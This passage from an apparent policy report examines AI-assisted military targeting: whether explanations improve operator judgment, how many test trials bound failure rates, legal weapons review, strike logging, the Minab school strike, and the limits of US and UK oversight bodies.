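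The percentages from these experiments should therefore not be used to forecast how often an air-defence crew will make a mistake. The finding that explanations make people accept more advice without making them better at judging it deserves more weight, because it appeared in 2020 with explanations that highlighted words and again in 2026 with explanations written in ordinary language. Agencies that buy explanation tools to help people catch errors should have to show that their own staff catch more errors with the tools than without them.

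### When explanations help, and how to design for it

Explanations helped people reject wrong advice when they could see the mistake. When the AI was wrong, people judging book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were about 5% more accurate with an explanation of its answer than with its confidence score. Most people found the reviews that the AI misjudged easy, and the researchers think people learned to rely on it less after seeing a few obvious mistakes. Likewise, an analyst can reject an alert about a double fence if the software marks the supposed fence and she can see that it is a hedge. She can't check the alert this way if the software reports only that "site layout" contributed 0.3 to the score.

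People also need enough knowledge and time to use an explanation. A physicist can judge whether a peak in a gamma-ray spectrum belongs to iodine, but a new border guard may be impressed by the same explanation without being able to judge it. Like the StarCraft players in DARPA's programme, an air-defence crew with a minute to decide would do better to study beforehand. A morning reviewing cases that the software got wrong would help them more than more explanation on the screen.

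The first change for the officer at the warehouse would be to show her the image before the label and ask what she sees. That takes time, so a unit might require it only for low scores or for targets near homes. The screen should then give both probabilities, 0.62 for a launcher and 0.30 for a fuel truck, and mark the parts of the image that support each. In the beer and book experiments, this kind of display made people more cautious about doubtful answers but no more accurate. The display should therefore include a way to resolve the doubt, such as a button that requests another image.

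A unit can also give the officer and the software different tasks. The software can search thousands of images for launchers while the officer checks who is nearby, how old the picture is and whether a strike would be lawful. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI that divided the work did better. But their 2024 review included only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and the benefit was not statistically significant.

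To test whether explanations improve judgment, an army has to count separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, and it needs enough wrong advice for the second count to be useful. Real bombs in luggage are too rare to show how alert airport screeners are, so airports insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images and record who notices them. An army could do the same with false launchers during exercises.

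## Testing before use and records afterwards

If explanations seldom help people catch a machine's mistakes, an agency might do better to show that the mistakes are rare. Medicine partly works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because patients in trials got better. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should likewise judge medical AI by careful evidence of its accuracy.

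The argument is strongest when a commander has to choose between two ways of doing the same job. If software mislabels 2 trucks in 100 and tired analysts mislabel 8, people near the trucks are safer with the software, whether or not anyone understands how it works. A low error rate also protects them when the officer is not paying attention, which an explanation cannot do.

But a drug trial is a good guide to later prescriptions only because future patients resemble those in the trial, doctors notice when patients die, and a headache doesn't change in response to the trial's results. An army testing an AI system can rely on these conditions much less.

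### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. For other numbers of trials, dividing 3 by *n* gives almost the same upper limit as the full calculation.

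| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Expected failures in 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 470 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | about 4,700 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | about 47,400 | 0.1 |

Even if a targeting process had made no errors in 300 trials, its testers still could not have ruled out nearly ten wrong targets among the 1,000 or more that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran.

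The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from drone videos of ten trucks are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Results from the desert are also weak evidence of how a system will perform in snow. A tester who wants to show a failure rate below 1% in each of 20 combinations of terrain and weather therefore needs 300 trials for each, or 6,000 in all.

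A computer can test a detection model on 30,000 labelled images overnight. Testing the whole decision process at that scale is not feasible, because each trial would need analysts, a targeting officer and a commander to work through a realistic case. Agencies therefore tend to have good statistics on the software but hardly any on the decisions people make with it.

Comparing two methods takes far fewer trials when one is much better. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited after the war with Iran began. About 100 images for each would be enough to show that a gap of that size was not due to chance. The figures describe an older version of Maven, but at that time nobody could have justified doing without explanations by claiming that Maven had proved reliable.

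### How war differs from the test range

Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to the same data. An overall figure therefore depends on the share of test images that show such conditions. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time in clear conditions and 30% in bad ones scores 60% if three-quarters of the images are clear. In a winter campaign with the proportions reversed, the same model would score 40%.

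A model's performance depends on place as well as weather. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not do well in Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ.

Medical regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale because they don't expect trials to find every danger. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a fatal side effect that affects one in 5,000. An army that trusts an AI system for its reliability needs a similar count of errors in use, but a strike often destroys the evidence of what was there. Suppose 30 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong thing and only three of these mistakes are ever discovered. The recorded error rate would be 0.3%, a tenth of the true one, and commanders might reasonably relax their checks as a result.

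Hegseth has cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at US Central Command from ten to one, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. With so few people looking for mistakes, a low number of confirmed errors is weak evidence that errors are rare.

An enemy who learns how a system fails can make it fail more often. Suppose a model misses 1% of launchers in tests, all of them under a particular kind of netting. An army that discovers this will buy that netting for every launcher, and the model will then miss nearly all of them. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

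Testers can hire people to play the enemy and hide launchers however they like. This finds weaknesses that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't show how often the system would fail in real use, because nobody knows whether the real enemy would be more or less ingenious. Proven reliability is a good substitute for explanation when developers have plenty of examples, conditions stay the same and nobody gains by fooling the system, as in reading the serial numbers on an army's own spare parts. It can provide only part of the case for trusting a system that searches for launchers, and very little of the case for trusting one that looks for secret weapons programmes.

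### Legal review of a model that keeps changing

Lawyers also examine weapons before armies use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974.

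An Article 36 reviewer asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether a treaty bans it. She does not approve particular strikes. She can judge an artillery shell from measurements of accuracy and blast, but for a drone that recognises launchers by camera she mainly needs to know what else it might attack, and she has to learn that from tests. A state does not have to show its reviews to anyone. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software such as Maven is a "means or method of warfare", so a state could field it without a review.

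Developers may retrain a model within weeks of its legal review, whereas a shell stays the same. Suppose the reviewed version of a drone's software finds 90 of 100 launchers and mistakes none of 300 ambulances for launchers. After an update, it finds 95 launchers but mistakes three ambulances for launchers. Its overall accuracy has risen from 97.5% to 98%, and the developers may call this an improvement. But the law protects ambulances, and the army no longer has the version the lawyer approved, which had never mistaken one for a launcher.

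Directive 3000.09 requires testing after changes to an autonomous weapon to check that its safety features still work. If testers reuse the same images after each update, developers will learn to pass those images, so testers must keep some images secret and add new ones. Reviewing every small change in full would either stop the updates or turn the review into a formality. A reviewer could instead set limits in advance, such as mistaking no ambulances for targets in 300 new images, and require a new review if an update exceeds those limits or the army wants to use the weapon in a different kind of place.

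The Pentagon may have little time to test models before using them. Hegseth's AI strategy calls for it to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

### Fewer testers, and a proposal for certification

In 1983 Congress created an independent office in the Pentagon to supervise operational testing, in which ordinary troops try out a weapon in realistic conditions. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports its findings to Congress and the defence secretary. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

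On 28 May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that made it harder to field weapons quickly. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the remaining staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

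The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test organisations, so Hegseth had some reason to complain of duplication. But each service wants its new weapons to succeed, and the office exists to check whether tests are realistic enough to reveal failures. Testers have decades of experience with trucks and ships but are still working out how to test AI, and Memorandum 11's requirement for "rigorous" testing adds to their work.

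ARI wants Congress to require a company to show, before the Pentagon awards it a contract, that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. The company would record the results on a standard model card, along with representative training data, the known ways the system fails and its suitable uses. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity come from a system's design, so operators can do little about them once the system is in the field.

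Buyers have the most power before they sign a contract, so it makes sense to ask for certification then. But a company without a contract may not have access to the classified images needed for a realistic test. If it certifies its launcher-detection model on public pictures instead, the certificate could give false assurance about how the model will perform where troops use it. A second test on military data before fielding would address this. The card would also need a version number and an expiry date, for the same reason that legal reviews do.

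### What a log has to hold

Even good tests will miss some failures, and someone will have to find out why they happened. An investigator looking into a strike on the warehouse would need to reconstruct what information the system had and what the people involved knew at the time.

| Record | What the investigator could learn at the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Input data and their age | Which radar image the model used, when the satellite took it, and when the intercepted call took place |
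| Model version and settings | Which launcher model ran, and that its threshold for display was 0.50 |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | What the officer asked the language model, and which three items the search returned |
| Output and confidence | The scores of 0.62 for a launcher and 0.30 for a fuel truck, and the exact text of any summary |
| What the operator saw | Whether the screen showed both scores, and which map layers were on |
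| What the operator changed | Whether anyone corrected the label, moved the coordinates or rejected an earlier detection |
| Approvals and times | Who approved the strike, and how long the request had been open |

The log should contain copies of these things, because links may not be enough. If someone corrects a linked database entry the next day, an investigator will see the correct information and not understand how the mistake was made. Another reason to save a language model's answers is that many models choose words partly at random, so the same question may produce a different answer the second time.

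A full log also lets a specialist try to explain the model's output after the operation. With the original image and the same version of the model, she can spend a week on heat maps and altered copies of the image, which the officer had no time for. She may find that the model relied on the warehouse's loading ramp. The developers could then fix the model and look for other detections with the same flaw.

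Such records would need little storage. If the images and text for each target took up 100 megabytes, a day with 1,000 targets would fill 100 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Secrecy is a more serious objection, since an enemy who stole the logs would learn what American sensors can see and how officers decide. Officers may also act differently if they expect lawyers to study every click. Airlines accept a comparable intrusion in the cockpit, with limits on who may listen to the recordings. Logs also can't fully establish how carefully an officer reviewed a request. If she approved it nine seconds after opening it, she cannot have studied the image for long, but if it was open for ten minutes, she may have been studying it or doing something else.

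### A Pentagon rule for software

The Pentagon already has a rule of this type for a different activity, software development. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Teams that use AI to write software must keep a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software". The record goes into a package of evidence that accompanies the software, much like the list of components that many suppliers already provide.

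The instruction treats code written by AI as "unverified input". A person must approve AI-generated changes to any function that affects security or safety, and the developers remain accountable for the result. According to MeriTalk, AI services approved for proprietary code must let designated authorities audit their use, and there are exemptions and special handling for some classified, intelligence and military code.

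A programmer who uses a language model to write the part of a targeting platform that matches phone calls to radar detections must record which model she used. But if the finished platform matches the wrong call to the warehouse, the passage on records does not require anyone to save the match, the score or the officer's response. Harper reports that Pentagon organisations must also check an AI capability's performance before deployment and monitor it in use, but the monitoring can consist of monthly averages, which don't help reconstruct a single strike. Still, the instruction shows that the Pentagon finds it practical to record model versions and datasets and is willing to treat a machine's output as unverified until a person has checked it, so it could apply both rules to target recommendations.

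### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval compound.

Counts of the dead differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports a total of 156 from the city's prosecutor, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and another count of 157, including 123 children. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Gulf News) reports that Iranian state media gave a figure of 168 and that nobody has made a final count. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170.

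The evidence points strongly to an American strike, though the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, and an initial military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. A UN fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Two munitions struck the school a short time apart. The second hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the attack was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

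The Pentagon's inquiry began in March and remains unpublished, so outsiders know its findings only through officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They said the military's main target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and noted them in a tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. NDTV reports that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site before the strike, though the rules did not require it.

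Accounts of the satellite imagery are harder to reconcile. Targeting staff reportedly used a seven-year-old picture that did not show the school. That picture would date from about 2019, but commercial images show that the walls between the school and the base were complete by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. Either the picture was older than reported, or it showed a school that nobody recognised. There were also newer satellite images, including one from 1 December 2025, less than three months before the strike, in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It shows the school walled off and people in front of it.

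Reports about AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that software comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the site had entered Maven with its old classification and come out as a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was faulty.

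These accounts are compatible. People put the wrong label in the database and failed to correct it, and others may have checked it less carefully because they thought the software would catch errors. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the early reports because it draws on more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom were familiar with the inquiry. It does not support the claim that an AI system chose to attack a school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point. It is also not known whether Claude, which was still part of Maven at the time, produced any text about the site.

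The following records would settle most of what is still in dispute.

| Open question | What published accounts say | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which image did staff use? | A seven-year-old one, though images from 2018 show signs of a school | The image's identifier and date, and who opened it |
| Did Maven propose the site or only rank it? | Officials say it came out as a recommended target, while Albergotti's sources describe a list made by people | The list that went into Maven, the ranked list that came out, and the software version |
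| Did a language model describe the site? | Claude helped to identify points of interest, with nothing specific about the school | The prompts, retrieved documents and answers |
| Did anyone verify the intelligence? | The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether staff carried out an optional check called target vetting | The reviewer's name, the time and the sources consulted |
| Was a commander thought to be there? | The UN mission says so, but Bloomberg's account, as reported, does not mention it | The intelligence report, and when someone attached it to the target |
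| What did the approving officer see? | Nothing public | A copy of the screen, with the time of approval |

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the UN mission's claim about a commander. If the claim is true, staff had a recent reason to strike as well as an old label, and the inquiry would have to explain a second intelligence failure.

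The software version matters too. According to NDTV, Palantir has since changed its product to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so an investigator who ran the Minab file through the current version might see a warning that nobody received in February.

Ordinary accuracy tests of Maven's detection models would not have prevented the strike, because the error was in a database entry. An explanation of the recommendation might not have helped either. "Recommended because it is an IRGC naval facility" would have accurately described the system's reasoning while still misidentifying the building. It would have been far more useful for the screen to show when someone last confirmed the classification, and from which image, because that would have given an officer a reason to ask for a new picture.

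This kind of check is feasible for targets that planners choose in advance. Comparing 1,000 sites with a recent image and a public map would take about 167 hours at ten minutes per site, or one working day for 21 people. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan. Software could do the first comparison and leave only the doubtful sites for people to check. It would still need access to the right sources, since the 2019 note was accurate but never reached the people choosing targets.

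Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Bills in the House and Senate would compel the Pentagon to hand over the report, but it may not include the logs. Without them, Congress would have to rely on the Pentagon's account of what Maven recommended and what the officers saw.

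## Who oversees these systems, and what they can see

Congress's dependence on the Pentagon's account of the Minab strike is part of a wider problem that Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes in *The Double Black Box* (2025). When a secretive agency uses a model whose outputs nobody can explain, overseers have to see into two black boxes, the agency and the model. Deeks fears this will make it much harder to tell whether officials are obeying the law, working competently and acting for reasons they could defend.

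Secrecy and the opacity of AI also each block the usual way of compensating for the other. Millions of people use commercial chatbots, so some of them notice flaws even though nobody can interpret the weights. A launcher-detection model on a classified network has few users, and they cannot discuss it in public. When an agency makes a secret decision without AI, an inspector with the right clearance can ask the officials for their reasons. If they reply that the software ranked a building first on a list, she still doesn't know why it ranked first.

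Secrecy probably hinders oversight more than the model's opacity does. An overseer looking into a strike on the warehouse would mostly need logs that take no special training to read, and an investigator of the Minab strike could find the outdated database entry without knowing anything about neural networks. The investigator would need access to the records, enough expertise to request the right ones, and some power to make the agency act on the findings. The table compares the main overseers on these points.

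| Overseer | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | What project teams share with it | Write guidance, build tools, test models | Three staff in February 2026 |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | Investigate and publish recommendations | The defence secretary can block some inquiries |
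| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most Pentagon records | Audit and report to Congress | Little access to intelligence analysis |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What government lawyers file | Refuse or restrict surveillance | No say over strikes |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Publish findings and advice | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |
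| Congressional committees | Classified briefings, documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Change laws and budgets | Few technical staff |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Agencies' records and systems for covert powers | Block warrants, inspect, report | No say over strikes |

### The Pentagon's own office

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's AI office, is the overseer closest to the systems. Most public information about its condition comes from GAO, which audits agencies for Congress and published a review on 14 October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the AI office writes guidance on responsible AI, while the armed services and defence agencies apply it. The division's job is to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. According to a biography of its chief from the National Cryptologic Foundation,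 the division also wrote the Pentagon's policy on generative AI and leads the teams that probe the most advanced models for weaknesses.

*Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a 2023 memo gave the division ten posts, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026, the division had filled three. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had recorded 378 uses of AI by that month, and that officials thought the true number was probably higher. If the three staff divided these uses equally and spent a week on each, they would need almost two and a half years, and developers would have replaced many of the models by then.

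The division also has limited independence. Until August 2025 the head of the AI office reported to the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon then placed the office under the official in charge of research and engineering, one step further from the top. The same office runs the Maven Smart System, so if the division found a serious problem with Maven, it would have to report it to people whose success depends on Maven. This arrangement does have an advantage, because staff who work beside developers can hear about a flaw while it is still easy to fix. But they need outside testers to turn to when their superiors don't want to listen, and Hegseth has halved the office that supervises operational testing.

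A working council is supposed to connect the division with the rest of the Pentagon. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that other work had got in the way, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble finding out what others had done when it was setting up its own oversight. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

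### What officials on ten projects reported

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each between June and August 2025, and updated its project summaries to March 2026. Those surveyed included the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's detection models, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. Some of the projects recognise targets automatically.

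Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and the other four said theirs had not, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Any system that finds targets or processes surveillance carries risks, and a competent team looks for them, so finding risks should not count against the six teams. The four that found none deserve at least as much attention, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked.

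Four officials said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's six responsible-AI tenets. EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that no requirement matched the tenets. Requirements specify what developers have to build. If the requirements for a launcher model leave out the confidence metrics that the tenets call for, the developer has little reason to display those metrics.

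Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding. Both points make the officials' answers less alarming, but the same answers would be harder to excuse now, because Memorandum 11 requires agencies to be able to monitor what their AI systems do.

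In written comments, the Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available in its classified environment, so staff cannot use them on the systems that outsiders are least able to check. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Trade secrecy adds a third box to Deeks's two, because even an official with every clearance may be unable to learn what data a company used to train its model.

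Ten projects are too few to represent hundreds, and GAO warned readers not to generalise from them. Even if GAO had picked the projects at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. The survey is better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are. It also found that all ten parts of the department had taken at least one step on governance, and that nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

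GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter setting out its responsibilities and how often it meets, and address the division's need for staff. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. GAO cannot compel it to act, and officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office was restructuring.

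### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Pentagon's inspector general has well over a thousand staff and a legal right to nearly all the department's records. The office can also subpoena contractors, which matters when an AI system's logs are stored on a supplier's servers.

DoD OIG's work on AI has mostly concerned management. In a review of the AI office in early 2025, it recommended making a plan to measure progress towards the Pentagon's AI goals and cleaning up overlapping policies. The Pentagon supplied a plan and said it was revising its guidance. Such a review could reveal that nobody is responsible for checking the launcher model, but it could not reveal that the model mistakes fuel trucks for launchers.

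The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate a system, but the defence secretary can prohibit an inquiry that would require access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers it necessary for national security. He must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also remove the inspector general. Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

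Missing records can obstruct an investigation even when nobody vetoes it. In December 2025 the office reported on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview, and Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so investigators relied partly on a transcript that *The Atlantic* had published. If nobody saved the prompts and scores from an AI-assisted strike, investigators would have no such substitute.

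GAO is more independent because it belongs to Congress, but its staff of about 3,500 covers the whole federal government. It can see most Pentagon records but much less of the intelligence agencies' work. A 2011 intelligence directive generally bars agencies from giving GAO information for reviews of their core activities, including analysis and analytical techniques. This restriction probably covers a model that searches for secret enrichment plants. The intelligence committees can ask about the model, but they cannot easily send in GAO's auditors to test the answers.

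GAO also depends on the Pentagon's own lists. An earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities, so auditors could not start with a complete list of what to examine. The Pentagon does not know how many of its people could help, either. GAO recommended that it set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and in August 2024 the Pentagon promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. It had provided no further information by September 2025, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026.

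Some of these difficulties begin with the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon does not require its buyers to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which terms on data rights and testing worked. If one team learns too late that its contract gives it no right to see a supplier's test results, the next team can make the same mistake.

### Judges, privacy officials and the British commissioner

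The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges who rule on requests for national security surveillance. Unlike auditors, they can refuse a request. They hear mainly from government lawyers, although they have been able to appoint outside experts since 2015. They learn about a computer system only if somebody describes it to them.

The court discovered this danger in 2009. The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records, and its computers compared the new records each day with an "alert list" of numbers. The government had told the judges that the agency had reasonable grounds to suspect every number on the list, but the agency had established such grounds for only 1,935 of 17,835. The mistake had lasted more than two years, and the agency explained that no single person there fully understood how the system worked.

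The system used no machine learning. It only matched numbers against a list, and any engineer could have explained a single match. It had become opaque because each person knew only one part of it and the judges were relying on a summary. An explanation tool would not have helped them, but a technician who could open the list and count the entries would have found the problem in an afternoon.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified programmes in more depth than judges can when they rule on a request. It covers only efforts to protect the country from terrorism, so it has no authority to review a search for foreign weapons programmes or an army's targeting software. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the three Democratic members of the five-seat board, leaving one member. The board needs three to open new reviews.

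Britain puts several of these jobs in one office. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge who leads about 15 other judges, a team of inspectors and a panel of technical advisers. When an intelligence agency wants to use one of its most intrusive powers, a minister signs a warrant and a judge must approve it. Inspectors can later examine how the agency used the power, including by looking in its computer systems. British intelligence agencies also need warrants to keep large datasets about people, most of whom are of no interest to them. The agencies may want these datasets to train models, so the commissioner's office can sometimes ask about training data before developers use it.

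When one body both approves warrants and inspects their use, the people who discover a problem work with the people who can refuse the next warrant. The arrangement still depends on agencies describing their activities honestly. In 2019 the commissioner learned that MI5, the domestic security service, had been holding data in breach of the rules, and that judges had approved warrants based on false assurances. He could then put MI5 under much closer supervision, a power that American inspectors general lack.

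His powers concern surveillance and other covert methods, so the defence ministry's own officials oversee British software for detecting launchers. The ministry has had an ethics panel since 2021 to advise, scrutinise and challenge it, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The panel does not approve systems. Neither country has an independent body that must agree before its forces use AI to choose targets.

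### What Congress has enacted

Congress could create one. It can also cut off a programme's money, which gives officials a strong reason to answer its questions. But its committees have too few people who can judge the answers, and much of what they know comes from reports that the law requires the Pentagon to write. The Pentagon has begun using AI to draft these reports, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. A language model that describes a radar detection and a rumour as "multiple sources" could make the same mistake in a report to the committee that is supposed to catch such errors.

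The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the main rules so far. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a cross-department team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. The framework is due in 2027, and the Pentagon must use it to assess its major systems by the start of 2028. Because this is a statute, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. The schedule is slow for a department that wants new commercial models within 30 days of release. The Pentagon could adopt a model in 2026 and stop using it before anyone has to assess it under the framework.

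The act also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Legislators can therefore find out how often the Pentagon waives review because it considers a need too urgent, but the public can find out only if the committees publish the number.

Members of Congress have proposed going further, for instance in the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. Such bills rarely pass on their own. Those that become law are usually added to the annual defence act, so the prospects of the current proposals depend largely on the act for fiscal 2027.

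That act was still unfinished as Congress headed into December 2026. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) recounts a year of poor relations and public disagreements between legislators and the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text and pass it. The hardest questions were how much to spend and how to respond to renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defence budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* describes both bills as still in progress. Congress had few working days left before 11 December, the deadline for avoiding a government shutdown.

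Oversight also depends on how Congress provides the money. The administration asked for $350 billion of its defence budget through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority pass a budget bill in the Senate without the other party's votes. The request included $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative. Senate rules largely confine such bills to budget matters, so legislators would struggle to add a condition such as requiring the drones they fund to log their targets. They can add that condition to an ordinary defence bill. Republican senators have moved nearly $69 billion of the request into an ordinary bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, but much of that money is for munitions.

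If the act fails, the bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when a new Congress meets. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In September he and two colleagues wrote to the administration that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of "effective governance". As chairman he could hold hearings and seek subpoenas for the Minab report and the logs behind it without waiting for a new law. The administration could refuse, and a court fight over military secrets might take years, but refusing a committee that controls an agency's legislation has consequences for the agency.

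That committee could start with two older recommendations. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One is to specify which organisations handle which parts of their joint work on AI. The other is to assign responsibility for identifying the AI workforce and set a timeline for doing it. An inquiry into a strike would go faster if the Pentagon could say who was responsible for the software.

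### "Any lawful use"

Suppliers can also provide oversight by refusing to sell a model for some purposes. Most AI companies publish a policy that restricts how customers use their models. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the company lifts those restrictions for the government, which may then use the model for anything the law allows. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for such clauses. GAO notes that the strategy defined responsible AI to include models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In 2021, the term had referred only to the Pentagon's own precautions.

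The clause matters most where the law sets few limits, because a use could be lawful and still alarm the company that supplies the model. No American statute generally prohibits a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Agencies can buy some data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a language model could combine purchased location records, social media posts and public files into a profile of almost anyone.

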